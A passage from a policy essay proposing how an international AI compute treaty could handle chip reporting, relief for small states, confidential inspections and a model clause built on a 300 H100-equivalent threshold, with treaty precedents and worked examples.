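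Advance notice matters because the number of chips can change quickly. Suppose a large state reports every three months, with figures that are 30 days old. If its stock triples each year, its true stock will be about 44 percent above the last reported figure by the time the next report arrives. More frequent reports would help, but it is simpler to require states to report large deliveries before they use the chips.

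Relief can then cover the rest of the paperwork. A small state could update its list once a year, describe in words what its chips do, and take longer to answer routine questions, but it would still have to let inspectors in as quickly as any other state.

### End dates, help and false claims

Relief under the Paris Agreement has no end date, relief under the Montreal Protocol lasted ten years, and the revised nuclear protocol stops applying when a state no longer qualifies. An AI agreement needs to end relief automatically when a state reaches the chosen number. It should also make relief expire every two years unless the state reapplies, so a government that forgot to do so would return to full reporting.

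Relief should come with help, because some states lack trained people and software. The IAEA's COMPASS programme helps countries build up their own nuclear accounting. According to the IAEA, Bolivia joined a new round of the programme in 2024, the same year it gave up its small quantities protocol. The two steps complement each other, though this doesn't prove that the help caused the change.

However, the agreement should not make basic reporting depend on whether a country receives help. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol lets a developing country declare that it cannot meet its limits because it received too little money or technology. The parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they next meet, and they can extend the pause. This was fair to countries that had to replace their refrigerators. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a frontier power could cite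 export controls as its reason to stop reporting, and finish several training runs before the next meeting.

A wrong number in a declaration, especially a first one, will often be an honest mistake. The state should be able to correct it without penalty if it said at the start what was uncertain. If inspectors find that a state with relief has too many chips, the relief should end immediately and the state should hand over full records for the period the relief covered. Deliberate concealment calls for a stronger response, such as an end to chip sales. Inspectors may struggle to prove that concealment was deliberate, so the loss of relief should not depend on that proof.

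### Keeping secrets without weakening the checks

A state that wants to keep the details of its data centres from other governments should be allowed to file them confidentially instead of getting relief, so that inspectors still see everything they need.

The agreement could set three levels of access. The public would see each country's total compute. Other governments would also see the number of chips of each type. Only inspectors would see details of the sites, customers and training runs, and a state could file even these details in the locked form described earlier.

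A *protected inspection* applies the same idea to a visit. The inspectors choose the building and the racks, while the host escorts them and covers screens or equipment unrelated to the check. Chemical weapons inspectors already work under similar rules, known as managed access. AI inspectors could count the chips and examine the links between them without seeing any code. To repeat part of a training run, they would need the trusted data centre described earlier, where they would learn only whether the record matched.

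Protected inspection should also cover military data centres. If a state still refuses to open a site, the inspectorate can calculate what the refusal might hide. For a closed site with 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed, 90 days of work comes to

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The inspectorate would then announce that it could not rule out a run of that size. Other governments would know how much the refusal mattered, but not what was in the building.

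The IAEA reports in much this way, publishing its conclusions about each group of states but keeping most of the underlying data confidential. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61 with the same agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A similar scale for AI would give states a reason to open more sites, because doing so would get them a better rating.

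Drafters should not copy the nuclear system's treatment of its most powerful members. The United States, China and three other nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards under voluntary agreements, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities in those states. This made some sense because the treaty was meant to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would exist mainly to check the states with the most compute, so it cannot let them choose which data centres inspectors see.

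### A model clause

The following clause assumes a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The dates and numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. A party's total is the number of AI chips on its territory plus those that its government and companies own or rent abroad, counted in H100-equivalents.
2. Every party shall list its chips by type and site within 90 days of joining. It shall report any new site or delivery of more than 100 chips before the chips start work, and shall admit inspectors. No relief applies to this paragraph.
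3. A party with a total below 300 may update its list once a year instead of every three months, describe the use of its chips in words, and answer written questions within six weeks instead of two. This relief does not cover chips that work for a customer with 300 or more worldwide.
4. Relief starts when the inspectorate has confirmed the total. It lasts two years, and the party may apply again.
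5. Relief ends when the total reaches 300, or when anyone in the country orders chips or approves a data centre that would take it there.
6. The inspectorate shall offer free software, training and staff to parties with relief. A delay in this help does not suspend paragraph 2.
7. Any party may correct its first list within one year without penalty, if it estimated at the start what was missing.
8. Any party may keep the details of sites, customers and training runs from other parties. It may not keep them from inspectors who ask to check them.
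9. If the inspectorate finds that a party with relief has a total of 300 or more, relief ends at once. The party shall file full records for the period of relief within 30 days. If it hid chips deliberately, the other parties shall stop selling it chips until inspectors have accounted for all of them.
10. The parties may change the number 300 by a three-quarters vote. The change binds every party.

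Paragraph 10 is meant to avoid the IAEA's long wait for individual states to accept the 2005 text. The WTO avoided that problem when it changed its review cycles. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision establishing the position to be taken* (2017) explains that such a change needs consensus but then takes effect for every member. A vote would be faster than consensus, and frontier powers should find it fairly easy to accept because they would be far above any likely threshold.

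Paragraph 7 gives a frontier power the one concession it has a good case for. China could report its large data centres immediately and spend a year tracing small owners and smuggled chips, and the United States would have the same right.

### Three invented states

Suppose three developing countries join. One has 200 H100e at its universities and no large data centre. Another has a single cluster of 5,000 H100e. The third is a frontier AI power with 2 million H100e. The table compares the model clause with a clause that copies the Paris concessions and lets each country decide whether it needs them.

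| State | Paris-style self-selection | Quantity rule in the model clause |
|---|---|---|
| No large data centre | Relief, if it asks | Relief, after a check of its total |
| One mid-sized cluster | Relief, if it asks, including old figures and no visits | Full reporting, with a year to correct the first list |
| Frontier AI power | The same relief as the others | Full reporting, with confidential details and a year to correct the first list |

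Both rules work well at first for the country with 200 chips, which would need about four years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of full speed. But if a company there orders 5,000 chips, the quantity rule ends the relief on the day of the order. Under Paris-style relief, the new chips might not appear in a report for years.

The country with one cluster is the hardest case. It may have only a few officials who know about AI, and its government might consider full reporting unfair. But the cluster could complete a prohibited run in 58 days. Full reporting would also be less work than it sounds, because there is only one site to list and visit, and the operator should already have records of who uses the chips. The main difficulty is that the government needs the legal power to demand those records from foreign customers. The agreement should give every party time to pass a law granting that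 power before its first list is due, and the inspectorate could help write it.

The frontier power gains most from self-selection, which lets it refuse visits, leave out small sites and report old figures. The earlier calculations showed that any one of these can hide a prohibited run. Under the quantity rule it would not qualify, because it has almost 7,000 times as many chips as the rule allows.

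If the three countries were developed, the right-hand column would not change, but the Paris-style clause would give none of them relief. The country with 200 chips would have to report in full even though it could hide almost nothing important. The Paris-style clause would also give two frontier powers different duties if one were developed and the other developing, while the quantity rule would treat them alike. Neither power is likely to see the different duties as fair for long.

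### If a frontier AI power refuses to join without relief

The obvious objection to this clause is that China or another frontier power might reject it. An agreement without China would lack the world's second-largest AI industry and might provoke a rival agreement. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe a possible future in which the United States and its allies write one AI treaty and China leads a group of developing countries in writing another. They think a broad treaty with vague first commitments could prevent this split, because governments can add stricter rules later.

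A suspicious government might join an AI agreement only if it is offered Paris-style relief. Once a state has joined, its officials get to know the inspectorate, its companies start to keep records, and other governments get regular chances to ask it questions.

Relief is difficult to withdraw. The IAEA has found this even with states that have little at stake, and a frontier power would defend its exemption much harder. Villalobos and Maas themselves warn that some governments treat a treaty's minimum duties as the most they have to do. Later agreements can also take a long time to come into force. The Kyoto Protocol did so eleven years after the climate convention it built on, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Delay isn't inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol came into force only four months after its parent treaty, but an AI agreement could not survive a wait as long as Kyoto's.

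Whether a weak agreement with China is better than a strict one without it depends on what the agreement is for. If states only exchange information, the weak one is better, because even a rough Chinese list would give other governments something to ask about, and nobody would have given up any training runs in return.

For a cap on training, the weak agreement that includes China is worse than the strict one that doesn't. American companies would have to stay under the limit while Washington had no reliable way to tell whether Chinese companies did. An American government would probably reject such a deal, or leave it as soon as it suspected cheating. The strict agreement has much the same weakness, since the United States is unlikely to limit itself while China remains free. But the weak agreement could also lead some governments to believe they were safe when they weren't, whereas under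 the strict one everyone would know that China was not bound.

A drafter can serve both purposes by dividing the agreement into two parts. The first would be an information exchange, open to all states, with light duties and generous relief. The second would contain the cap, the full reporting duties and the model clause, and would start only when both the United States and China had accepted it. Villalobos and Maas favour a similar mixture, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. They also want compliance checks to begin immediately and suggest deadlines for negotiating the missing parts.

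Many treaties come into force once states with a certain share of the relevant activity have joined. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 and China about 10 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the cap could not start without the United States, but it could start without China, because all other countries together have about 90 percent. It would be simpler to name both countries as required members.

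Other benefits could then replace relief as the reason to join. Villalobos and Maas suggest that access to markets and to some of the benefits of AI could depend on compliance. China might value easier access to advanced chips, which the United States can offer, more than permission to file incomplete reports. The inspectorate would have to record where those chips went, which would also improve the count.

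However, the seller may want the deal too much to insist on proper checks. The United States has negotiated a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which still needs approval from American lawmakers. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that the deal does not include the Additional Protocol, the standard agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA's chief was content with the inspections the deal does provide, but outside experts objected that it leaves Saudi Arabia free to enrich uranium. An AI agreement should therefore set the reporting duties before anyone negotiates over chips.

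It is also possible that China would accept the strict version, since a cap that bound American companies would be very valuable to a country that is behind in AI. Paris-style relief would do nothing to persuade the United States to join, which may be harder than persuading China.
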